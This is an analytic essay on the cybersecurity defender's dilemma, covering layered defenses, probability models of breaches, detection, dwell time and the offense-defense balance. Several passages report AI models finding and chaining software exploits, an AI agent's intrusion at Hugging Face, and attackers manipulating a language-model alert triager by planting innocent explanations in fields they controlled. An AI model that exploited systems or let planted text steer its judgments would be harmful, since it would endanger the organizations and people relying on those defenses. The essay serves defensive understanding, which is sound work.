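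Mark Dowd, who studies attack tools at the defense contractor L3Harris, gave a similar account from the attacker's side. In the slides for a 2021 talk, *Security Technology Arms Race 2021*, he named isolation (barriers such as sandboxes) as the main reason attacks had become so much more expensive. Each link in a chain adds the cost of finding a flaw and developing a reliable exploit. Other protections make many flaws useless to attackers, and Dowd estimated that half of the bugs he had found in the preceding several years were unexploitable. He concluded that most attackers could no longer afford such chains.

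The costs don't simply add up, though. Dowd describes a new junior employee who began attacking Google's Chrome browser around 2013, found nothing for six months, and then found four bugs in two weeks. The first exploit took the employee two months, and each of the others took a week. An attacker who already knows the software can therefore build the next exploit much more cheaply. An attacker can also use one exploit on many victims. If a thousand shops run the same software as the parts company, a chain that costs $60,000 pays for itself with the second shop. Defenders therefore have to make an attack cost more than the attacker can take from all the systems it works on, which for common software is a much harder standard to meet than the one in Gaynor's summary.

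Gaynor acknowledges another weakness in the argument. A defender who underestimates the attackers' resources, or misjudges how much they value the target, can reason carefully and still wrongly conclude that a system is secure enough. Gaynor's example is a defender who plans for "script kiddies", amateurs using other people's tools, and then faces the GRU, Russian military intelligence. By the maxim's standard, nobody would have declared the system secure. Gaynor recommends erring on the side of caution. He adds that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, so they should have people attack the system instead of guessing.

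One flaw can be enough when an attack bypasses a system's other protections. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. It was a 17-year-old stack overflow in the code that checks the identity of computers requesting files over the network, and it let an attacker take complete control of the server without logging in. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the flaw from reading the source code, because compilers usually add a check that catches this kind of overflow. But the compiler setting FreeBSD used added the check only to functions with a certain type of data, and this function had a different type. FreeBSD also didn't randomize where its core was loaded in memory, so the attacker didn't need a second flaw.

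### Many paths, several layers

Each defense that an attacker on a given path must get past is a layer. Putting several layers on each path, so that the failure of one doesn't decide the outcome, is called defense in depth. The maxim's defenders can reply that there are also many paths. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry association, combines the two facts in a structure it calls "OR-of-ANDs". The attacker has to bypass the first layer *and* the second *and* the third on a path, but it is enough to do this on one path *or* another. If *b* is the chance of bypassing a layer, then

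chance of a breach = 1 − ∏(paths) [1 − ∏(layers) *b*],

where ∏ means multiplying across all the paths or layers. The inner product is the chance that an attack on one path succeeds. One minus that is the chance that it fails, and the outer product is the chance that the attacks on all the paths fail.

If an attacker bypasses each of three layers 10 percent of the time, an attack on that path succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and the paper describes its numbers as plausible guesses from practitioners' experience. It presents its model as a way to see relationships and warns against using it to calculate a real company's risk.

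In this example, adding a fourth layer of the same quality to every path would reduce the total from 9.5 to about 1 percent. Removing 90 of the 100 paths would have almost the same effect, but adding the fourth layer to only one path would leave the total at 9.4 percent. The maxim therefore holds only in part when defenses are layered. The defender still has to think about all the paths, and excellent protection on one of them helps very little.

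Real attack paths also differ in how likely they are to succeed. In another of the paper's examples, an attacker can reach a production database in two ways. One is to attack it directly, getting past a patched flaw, a divided network and encryption. The other is to steal a developer's stored password by email. With the paper's inputs, the direct attack succeeds once in ten billion attempts (the paper gives one in a billion because of a multiplication error) and the theft about once in 2,200. Practically all the risk comes from the theft, so adding another layer against the direct attack would barely reduce it.

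The formula assumes that the paths are independent, but they usually aren't, and this can help the defender. Suppose all 100 paths to the payroll end at the same login page, which is the third layer on each path and has a 10 percent chance of being broken. The chance of a breach is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.3 percent. If the company makes this one page ten times less likely to be broken, the chance of a breach drops to about 0.6 percent. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise argues that measures such as a second login factor can block many paths at once. Shared connections can also help an attacker, since one stolen administrator's password may open many paths.

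### More attempts and more layers

Andrew Lohn, a researcher now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how many layers a defender needs as attacks multiply. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, calls it a "blockade" when the defender relies on attackers failing to get past every layer. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ,

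where *p* is the probability that a single layer fails, *n* is the number of layers and *N* is the number of independent attacks. An attack gets past all *n* layers with probability *p*ⁿ, and the rest is the same arithmetic of repeated attempts as in the Brighton example. With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and *N* = 100, the formula gives the same 9.5 percent as before.

When *L* is small, it is approximately *N* × *p*ⁿ, so the risk grows in proportion to the number of attacks but shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time, one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attacks, and six more cancel out a millionfold increase. The table shows how many layers are needed to keep the chance of a breach at or below 0.1 percent.

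| Independent attacks | Layers needed if each fails 10% of the time | Layers needed if each fails 43% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 |
| 1 million | 9 | 25 |
| 1 billion | 12 | 33 |

In the 2026 paper, Lohn calculated that ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time would hold five attackers to a 0.1 percent chance of success. The defender can also improve the layers instead of adding more. Ten layers that each fail about 11 percent of the time would hold five million attacks to the same 0.1 percent chance.

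This is a much better position for the defender than the maxim suggests, but the table's requirements are harder to meet than they look. Layers cost money, slow people down and annoy them, as Lohn notes, and few people would tolerate working under 33 of them. Also, only layers on the attacker's path count. The parts company may own nine security products, but if a forged email has to get past only two of them, *n* is two for that path.

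The meaning of *N* matters as much. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may attack a server a million times in the same way. If the first attempt fails, so will the rest, and *N* is effectively one. Lohn returned to the model in 2026 because AI systems might make attacks both numerous and different from one another. There are signs that they can make attacks numerous. In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) reports that investigators of an AI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That many independent attacks would almost certainly get through three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time, but would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of getting through seven such layers. However, many of the 17,600 actions must have been steps in the same attack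 or variations on it, so the effective *N* was probably far lower.

### Layers that fail together

The exponent in Lohn's formula depends on layers failing independently of one another. A common cause is a single fault or method that defeats several layers at once. Suppose that one attack in 100 exploits a common cause and gets past all three layers, while the other 99 face them separately. The chance of success is then

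0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 1.1 percent,

eleven times the original 0.1 percent. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. With six layers the chance is still 1.0 percent, and it stays there however many the defender adds. If 100 attacks each have this 1 percent chance of hitting the common cause, at least one succeeds 63 percent of the time, even against infinitely many layers.

Lohn did consider dependence in 2019, but in a milder form. He multiplied the chance of getting past all the layers by a factor *f* for every layer after the first, which gives *f*ⁿ⁻¹*p*ⁿ. If *f* is about 3.3, three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time let through 1.1 percent of attacks, the same as in the example above. A fourth layer would reduce this to 0.4 percent in Lohn's model, but only to 1.0 percent if the layers fail together because of a single fault that defeats them all. A defender who has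 watched three layers fail together 1.1 percent of the time can't tell whether to buy a fourth without finding out why.

The classic evidence that separate defenses share failures comes from software reliability. Engineers had proposed running several independently written versions of a program and taking a majority vote, assuming that different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before acceptance. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the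 answers with those of an earlier, heavily tested program.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, when about 126 would be expected if versions with those failure rates failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The programmers had not copied from each other, and the shared faults appeared in versions from both universities. Several people had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero, or 180 degrees when that point is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places.

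Knight and Leveson had tested one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and concluded only that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than independence predicts. Some advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The analogy to security is imperfect. A firewall and a password check do different jobs, so they should have fewer mistakes in common than 27 solutions to the same problem. But the experiment's million inputs were random, whereas an attacker would search for exactly those inputs on which several defenses fail.

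Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The 1986 result is a reason for caution, since versions from a single model could well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

Common causes in security can be much more direct than a shared misunderstanding, because the defenses are themselves software and have flaws. Soon after Heartbleed became public, an attacker used it against an organization's VPN appliance, a device meant to let only employees connect remotely to the internal network. According to the security firm Mandiant, the attacker read logged-in employees' session tokens from the device's memory. A session token is data that marks a user as having passed the device's checks. The attacker used the tokens to take over the employees' connections,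 bypassing the password, the second login factor and a check that the connecting computer belonged to the organization. All three layers depended on the device keeping its tokens secret, so one flaw in the device defeated them all.

Cryptography creates a similar dependence on a larger scale. Dowd points out that it underlies almost every kind of protection, including private messages, logins and the signatures that show whether a software update is genuine. One flaw in a common cryptographic library could therefore let an attacker read messages, impersonate users and install fake updates.

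Testing can reveal common causes like these but can't rule them out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that nobody can establish by experiment that programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. A tester can check that three layers let through only one attack in 1,000 by running some tens of thousands of attacks, but checking that nine layers let through only one in a billion would take tens of billions. The smaller the product of the layers' failure probabilities, the more the defender has to take it on trust. Knight and Leveson advised looking for common causes deliberately and changing the design to remove them, as hardware designers do. At the parts company this would mean asking, for example, whether one stolen administrator password would let an attacker switch off the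 firewall, the monitoring and the backups.

### Layers against AI attackers

In a December 2025 op-ed for The National Interest, which CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes, Lohn argued that AI-assisted hacking poses a deeper threat than new tools: core defenses like defense in depth break down against attackers who adapt and operate at large scale. In May 2026 he reached a more hopeful conclusion, that small increases in the number or quality of layers may protect against exponential increases in independent attacks.

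The two positions are compatible, because the hopeful result mainly concerns *N*, the number of attacks. AI may also raise *p*, the chance that each layer fails, and that increase multiplies across the layers. If six layers each fail 10 percent of the time, one attack in a million gets through. If better attackers raise the failure rate to 30 percent, about 730 in a million do, which is as bad as facing 730 times as many attacks. Lohn notes this effect of weaker layers, and adds that AI could also strengthen them, for instance by checking so many alarms that defenders can make the alarms more sensitive. He separately models attackers who learn from their failures, and in that case the defender's chances depend on detecting them.

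Evidence so far shows AI getting through some kinds of defensive layer and failing against others. Carlini and colleagues scanned the core of the Linux operating system several thousand times with Mythos Preview. The model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but Linux's layered protections kept it from exploiting any of them. It did better when it started as an ordinary user on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it chained two, three or four flaws to gain complete control. One protection it had to overcome places the system's code and data at random positions in memory, so that an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know where to write. The model used one flaw to read the positions and another to write to memory.

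Carlini and colleagues conclude that layers which merely make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain valuable, and they include random memory positions among these even though the model got past them. Repeating tedious steps would not have been enough to do so, and the model needed an additional flaw. Still, a hard barrier is only as strong as that additional flaw is hard to find. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to both exploit individual flaws and combine the results into complete attacks.

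In the attacks on six Firefox releases, the sandbox was the hard barrier, but finding a way out of it cost little. A comparable attack on Chrome failed after a hundred times the spending. Chrome has a sandbox too, so counting layers would not have revealed this difference.

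## Detection and the intruder's dilemma

A layer that an attacker can break is still useful if breaking it takes time or leaves traces, because the defender may notice the attack before it reaches its goal. Detection also calls into question the premise that an attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails. If a failed attempt to break into the payroll system leads an administrator to check the logs, the attacker may also lose the access they already had to the web server.

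In 2009, Bejtlich described an "intruder's dilemma" as a counterpart to the defender's dilemma. He wrote that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start incident response, the work of investigating an intrusion and removing the intruder. An indicator might be a login at an odd hour or a connection to an unfamiliar server. Bejtlich thought that even an intrusion on a single machine leaves enough kinds of trace to make detection possible, and that detection becomes more likely as the intruder spreads to other machines.

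He added that whether the defender can detect anything depends on how much of the network the defender can see. Security teams often can't control this because other departments own the computers. If nobody at the parts company keeps records from the web server, an intruder there can leave any number of traces without consequence.

David Bianco, a security engineer at the retailer Target, put the point more strongly in the slides for *Five Lies and a Truth* (2021), writing that attackers "have to get it right through the entire attack" and that defenders need to detect them only once. He argued that the usual maxim covers only the moment of entry. Even a zero-day gives the attacker just a foothold, and defenders can watch for what the attacker does next.

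Both versions make the defender's task sound easier than it is. After noticing a trace, somebody still has to recognize it as a sign of an intrusion and then remove the intruder in time. Bejtlich was clear about the first step in *Incident Detection Paradigms*, where he treated every alert as only the start of an analysis. That analysis needs stored evidence, such as system logs and network records. Analysts who learn of a new indicator can also search this evidence for intruders they missed.

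### Layers as delay

The 2019 paper in which Lohn described blockades also covers a strategy called "delay", in which the defender expects every layer to fall and uses each one to hold the intruder up until someone notices. If the defender discovers intruders at a rate *λ*, so that discovery takes 1/*λ* on average, and each of *n* layers takes a time *τ* to get past, the chance of passing them all unseen is

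exp(−*λτn*).

If an intruder at the parts company needs a day for each layer, and the administrators take two days on average to notice, *λτ* is 0.5. The intruder then gets past three layers unseen 22 percent of the time, six layers 5 percent of the time and twelve layers 0.25 percent of the time. These chances depend only on the product of *λ*, *τ* and the number of layers, so doubling the speed of detection has the same effect as doubling the number of layers.

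Lohn assumed that intruders hide all traces of the layers they have already passed, which favors the attacker. His assumption of a constant detection rate is more doubtful because, as he notes in the later paper, attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. An intruder who takes ten times as long but is ten times harder to notice in any given hour has exactly the same chance of being caught, so slowing intruders down helps only if they remain about as visible.

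### Attackers who learn from failure

In 2026 Lohn combined the two strategies in a model that counts attempts instead of hours. Each attempt breaks a layer with probability *p*, and a broken layer stays open to that attacker. Each attempt also has a probability *d* of being noticed, in which case the defender removes the attacker and repairs all the layers. An attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before breaking a layer, or *m* = *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times for *n* layers. Lohn therefore put the chance of getting through unseen at

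(1 − *d*)ᵐ.

Lohn's example has 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt. With *p* at 5 percent and *m* at 15 × 19 = 285, each attacker's chance of success is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in 2.2 million. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4.4 percent, which fits his figure of less than 5 percent.

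This result is much too favorable to the defender, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Real attackers would vary, and those who fail only a few times are the most likely to get through unseen. The formula for repeated attempts with a risk of being stopped, *p*/(*p* + *c* − *pc*), accounts for this variation. With *p* and *c* both at 5 percent, an attacker gets past a layer unseen 51 percent of the time, whereas Lohn's average implies 38 percent. Over 15 layers the difference grows to a factor of 100. About one attacker in 22,000 gets through all 15, so among 100,000 attackers a breach is 99 percent likely. If the defender can notice successful attempts as well as failures, a breach is still 87 percent likely.

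| Defense against 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach if all have average luck | Chance of a breach if luck varies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 5% detection per attempt | 4.4% | 99% |
| 22 layers, 5% detection | 0.005% | 4% |
| 30 layers, 5% detection | about 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| 15 layers, 10% detection | about 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |

Lohn's broader conclusion, that modest improvements can offset a very large number of attackers, still holds after the correction. Adding seven layers or doubling the detection rate brings the risk back to a few percent or less. But anyone who took the figure of 15 layers literally would almost certainly suffer a breach.

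The model's result also depends heavily on attackers needing many attempts. Lohn mentions an extreme case in which an attacker fails once at each layer and then knows how to beat it. Getting through 15 layers then takes only 30 attempts, and at the same detection rate, more than a fifth of such attackers would finish undetected.

### When most alarms are false

A defender could reach a detection rate of 5 percent per attempt by making the alarms more sensitive, but this would also produce more false alarms. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that false alarms can make an apparently accurate detector useless when intrusions are rare.

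His example is a site with a few dozen users whose computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions take place each day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million, or 0.002 percent, come from an intrusion. Suppose the detector catches 70 percent of intrusions and gives a false alarm for one harmless item in 1,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.00002 × 0.7) / (0.00002 × 0.7 + 0.99998 × 0.001) = 1.4 percent.

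Axelsson groups each day's records into 100,000 events of ten. The detector gives about 100 false alarms a day and, on average, 1.4 real ones.

| False alarms per harmless event | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, if the detector catches 70% of intrusions | The same, if it catches all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% | 67% |

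Catching every intrusion adds little to the result compared with the large improvement from reducing false alarms. Axelsson argued from studies of power station and paper mill operators that people stop trusting an alarm even when half of its warnings are real. He also recalled old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Security analysts still have to sort through many alerts unrelated to any real attack. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites measurements from one large operations center, where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. An analyst there who read 100 randomly chosen alerts a day would see one linked to a real attack about every 100 days.

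Bejtlich's argument suggests a reply, since an intruder usually leaves several traces and the defender can look for them together. Suppose two detectors make their mistakes independently, and an alarm from either one alone has a 1.4 percent chance of being a real intrusion. When both go off for the same event, that chance rises to 91 percent. However, both catch the same intrusion only 49 percent of the time. Independence is also as doubtful here as it is for layers, because a single software update could easily set off both detectors.

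Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this idea on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test networks. They ranked each alert by signs such as how many different alerts had occurred on the same machine at around the same time and how rare each kind of alert was. A crashing PDF program, a new user account or heavy outgoing traffic might mean nothing alone, but all three on one machine within a day could well mean data theft. On average, a real alert ranked above a false one 92 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when they sorted alerts by the severity level assigned by each rule's author.

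That is a large improvement, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. If 10,000 false alerts arrive for every real one, an analyst reading from the top would read about 800 false alerts on average before reaching the real one, instead of 2,800. The analyst does better when an attack sets off many alerts, because finding the highest-ranked one may be enough.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured detection by how many attacks a team finds for a fixed number of false alarms. He simulated a network modeled on Google's published descriptions of its own network, with 26 types of attack. Rules that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73 percent of the attacks but gave 4,640 false alarms a day. When the team could tolerate only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1 percent. A method that added up weak signals about the same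 person or machine found 49 percent with at most ten false alarms a day.

Canale describes his simulation as a best case because it logs every part of the network. The simulated defender therefore has the visibility that Bejtlich required. On real login records from a single source, Canale's methods detected the activity of a team of testers only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

Language models can read far more alerts than people can, but they make mistakes, and their error rates are hard to measure because attacks are rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 30 false alerts in one test set and recognized four of the five real ones. A model that wrongly flagged one false alert in 20 would still have a 21 percent chance of dismissing all 30. At the operations center in the survey, a model with that error rate would flag about 500 false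 alerts for each real one.

In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw but dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Attackers could make it dismiss more by writing innocent explanations into fields they controlled. The results improved when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and the model, Gemini 4, could close only some of the others. This system found 61 percent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In fresh simulations, the system found 57 percent of attacks and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17 percent of attacks when Canale had not used their types to tune it, so an attacker with a new method would have had a much better chance of escaping detection.

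### Attempts that leave no trace

In Lohn's model of attackers who learn, the defender has a chance to notice each attempt. But an attacker who searches for flaws in a private copy of the software, as Schell described, can fail thousands of times without touching the target. Suppose the attacker can rehearse ten of the example's 15 layers on the copy and has to attempt only the other five on the defender's system. The chance of getting through unseen rises from one in 22,000 to about one in 28. For this part of the attacker's work, the premise that attackers can fail without consequence is correct, apart from the money and time the search takes.

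*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's investigations, indicates how well such preparation works. Mandiant estimated that attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before the patch came out. Defenders who relied on patches would have been too late in many of these cases.

Bianco replies that the exploit provides only the foothold. The attacker can buy the same web server as the parts company and practice on it, but can't buy a copy of the company's network, with its passwords, forgotten machines and staff habits. The intruder has to explore these in place, which can leave traces. This is a good reply for networks like the company's, but it is weaker for a system that thousands of customers run in the same configuration, and it fails for a single-step attack like Heartbleed.

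Intruders can also explore a network while looking like employees. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that 82 percent of the company's 2025 detections involved no malicious software. An intruder with a clerk's real password can log in and use the programs already on the machine, so a search for malicious files finds nothing. The defender has to judge whether the clerk's behavior is unusual, and people often do unusual things, so false alarms are again a problem. Axelsson adds that a system that learns what is normal by watching may gradually learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal too.

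Such intruders can still be detected. The 82 percent are cases that CrowdStrike did detect, though the figure doesn't measure how many quiet intruders nobody caught. A clerk's account that copies the whole customer database at night looks odd even if the password is right. Decoys, which no employee has a reason to touch, can also raise alarms with far fewer false positives.

### How long intruders stay

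The time between an intruder's entry and its discovery is called dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get inside by being hired. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software, averaged 393 days. By then, organizations that delete logs after 90 days, as is common, could no longer find out how the intruder got in or search old evidence, as Bejtlich recommended.

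Organizations detected the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of all cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. They learned of it from third parties in 34 percent and from the attackers in the remaining 14 percent. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock or steal data and demand payment, 44 percent of victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who had by then completed the attack undetected.

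These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so typical stays may be longer. If one intrusion stayed hidden forever for every two that Mandiant investigated, the true median would equal the 75th percentile of Mandiant's cases. The figures are also biased in the other direction, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never need to call Mandiant. Better detection can raise the measured dwell time when defenders uncover an intrusion that began a year earlier. The rise from 11 to 14 days therefore doesn't show that defenders got worse at detection. Mandiant attributes it mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean cases.

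Criminals move much faster than this. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal groups fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant reports that groups which specialize in breaking in now hand their access to a second group after a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, but the second group may start work later, so the 22 seconds don't measure the time until harm begins.

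At these speeds, delay alone does little to protect a defender. Suppose ten layers each delay an intruder by 29 minutes, and discovery takes a median of 14 days. Lohn's formula gives the intruder about a 99 percent chance of passing all ten undetected. The comparison is rough, since it combines two companies' figures for different sets of intruders, but the gap between the total delay and the discovery time is so large that better data would be unlikely to close it. To reduce the intruder's chance to 10 percent, the defender would have to discover intruders within about two hours on average.

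### Harm before the response

Some attackers finish before defenders can realistically respond. According to it-daily's *Breakout time shrinks*, an intruder in one case from CrowdStrike's data began copying data out four minutes after getting in. Bejtlich accepted that short visits and small thefts are harder to detect, but thought both helped the defense because they limit what the intruder can achieve. This is often true of espionage, where the value comes from months of reading someone's mail, but not of stealing a password file or an encryption key, which an intruder can copy in a second.

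Defenders can slow some attacks. Lohn suggests requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers and locking accounts after failed logins. Mandiant recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent, since a minor infection may be the start of a handover to a more dangerous group. But Axelsson's problem applies here too, because most of these alerts will still be false and analysts would have to investigate them faster. Automatic responses could help where mistakes do little harm. If a program disconnects a clerk's computer by mistake, the company loses an hour of the clerk's work, but disconnecting the web server would take its online shop offline.

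The intruder's dilemma is therefore an answer to the claim that defenders lose in the sense of suffering serious harm. It doesn't help someone who must certify, as in Schell's case, that a computer has no flaws, because an unused flaw leaves no trace. It also does little to keep attackers out, since most of the traces Bejtlich and Bianco have in mind appear after entry. Even against serious harm, it works only when the harm takes longer than detection and response together. The parts company may well catch a thief who needs three weeks to find and copy the payroll, but it won't catch one who only wants the password file on the web server and gets it with the first request.

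## The attacker's freedom and the defender's constraints

The last premise of the dilemma is that attackers, unlike defenders, are free to choose when to act. An intruder who needs only one request can send it when the defender is least ready. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. He asked how AI might change each argument, without trying to decide which side wins overall. The table groups all eighteen by subject.

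| Subject | In favor of defense | In favor of offense |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of action | Defenders determine the digital terrain, can observe their networks and can provide computing power on the spot | Attackers choose whom to strike, when to strike and what to aim for, and targets are easy to find |
| Organization | Defenders outnumber attackers and can make their systems resilient | Defense requires reliability and has more bureaucracy |
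| Law and politics | Attackers are illegitimate and risk escalation | |
| Hurdles | Attackers must penetrate all defenses, which takes time | Attackers need only one success |
| Shared weaknesses | | Developers repeat the same mistakes in many systems, and many systems depend on one component |

The arguments about freedom of action and organization bear most directly on the premise.

### Choice of target against control of the terrain

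Attackers can wait until a new flaw becomes public and many targets are weaker than usual, or attack a power grid in the middle of winter. Ransomware criminals can look for the hospital or school with the worst defenses. Some attackers have less choice. If soldiers need a cyberattack to open the doors of a certain building when they arrive, the attacker has one target and one date. A spy who wants a particular parts company's payroll can't take another firm's instead.

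Suppose 1,000 shops use the same web software, and each has a 1 percent chance, independently of the others, of having a known flaw open today. A thief who wants one particular shop's database has a 1 percent chance of finding it exposed, while a thief who will take any shop's database has a 99.996 percent chance of finding at least one. The freedom to choose a target therefore greatly improves an attacker's odds, but only if any target will do.

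Defenders control the environment in which an attack takes place. An old rule of thumb in land warfare is that attackers need three soldiers for each defender, partly because defenders can dig trenches and place artillery on hilltops. Lohn suggests that defenders of computers may have even more control. They decide which machines can connect to each other, which software to run and who may log in. They can make these choices before a system goes live, and if they change them later, an intruder may lose a foothold just when trying to use it. They can also run large analyses on their own hardware, whereas an intruder who scans a gigabyte of software on those machines risks discovery.

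These powers help only defenders who use them. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said his people took the time to know a network better than its designers did. The hackers knew which technologies were actually running, while the designers knew which ones they had meant to use. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because a program on it depends on something older than the iPhone. The airport nominally controls that machine, but decisions made 20 years ago leave it few options.

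Control of the terrain therefore helps most when designers plan a system for defense from the start. It can also protect the parts company from a thief who will take any shop's data, since the company only has to be a less attractive target than other shops. The 1,000 shops as a group gain little, because the thief moves on to another shop.

### Bureaucracy against numbers

Nearly everyone has computers to defend, and relatively few people attack them. When one defender discovers a new method of attack, security companies can quickly update all their customers' systems to detect it. Attackers share tools too, but defenders can read the same forums and download the same tools.

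Sharing spreads knowledge, but each organization still has to act on it. A defender's systems have to keep running, and patches can break them, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, grounding airlines. An attacker whose program crashes can often try again, unless the crash gives the method away. Defenders may also need approval to buy a tool or wipe an infected computer, while an attacker can put a program on a classified network without any. Ellis points out that an attacker's AI model doesn't need approval from a change advisory board, the committee that reviews changes to live systems in many companies. Some attackers have bureaucracy too, especially the agencies of Western democracies, but Lohn thinks criminals and terrorists have much less of it than their targets.

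Some of the defender's delay is sensible. Suppose that installing a patch untested has a 2 percent chance of taking down the parts company's shop, at a cost of $50,000, and that a week of testing would remove this risk. Installing it at once costs $1,000 on average. If the chance of a $100,000 attack through the flaw during that week is 0.5 percent, waiting costs $500 on average, so the company should test first. If the attack becomes ten times as likely, waiting costs $5,000 and the company should install the patch at once. A rule requiring a week of testing for every patch can be right for years and then become wrong when attackers get faster.

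Defenders' advantage in numbers outweighs their slow approval processes when one organization can act for many. If a browser maker sends out an automatic update, its engineers test the fix once and nobody at the parts company has to approve it. With systems like the payroll server, every customer has its own setup and has to test the patch separately, so defenders' numbers help mostly with getting the warning out.

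### Chismon's argument about AI

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His post *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

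An attacker can test whether an exploit works and see the result. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recounts Chismon's reasoning that automated tools handle such clear signals well. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal on its own, can keep trying variations until one succeeds. Defensive work often has no such signal. If the parts company adds a firewall rule and nothing happens for a month, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

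Defenders also make changes to the live systems they protect, so a patch can take down the VPN or a new firewall rule can break part of the business. Because such mistakes can do as much harm as an attack, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by a defender and one caused by an attacker. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats other examples from the post, such as getting the budget to replace an old server or finding a time to install patches. An AI agent can't settle these, because they are questions about money, priorities and blame.

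The argument is strong for changes to live systems but weaker for other defensive work. A defender who searches for flaws can test them and get the same clear signal as an attacker, as Mozilla did. So if Chismon is right, AI should speed up finding flaws much more than fixing them on machines in use. Attackers also don't always get a clear signal. Chismon counts avoiding detection among the attacker's technical problems, but an intruder who sees no reaction can't tell whether the defender has noticed nothing or is quietly watching.

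MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) makes a different objection, that attackers automated their work long before modern AI. The ransomware WannaCry spread on its own to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, and the malware Emotet replied to emails in its victims' names. Lohn similarly suggests that extra speed may help defenders, particularly in installing patches widely, more than it helps attackers, who are already fast. This is plausible where the delay comes from too few people working through too long a list, but a faster tool will help little where the delay comes from a committee that meets once a month.

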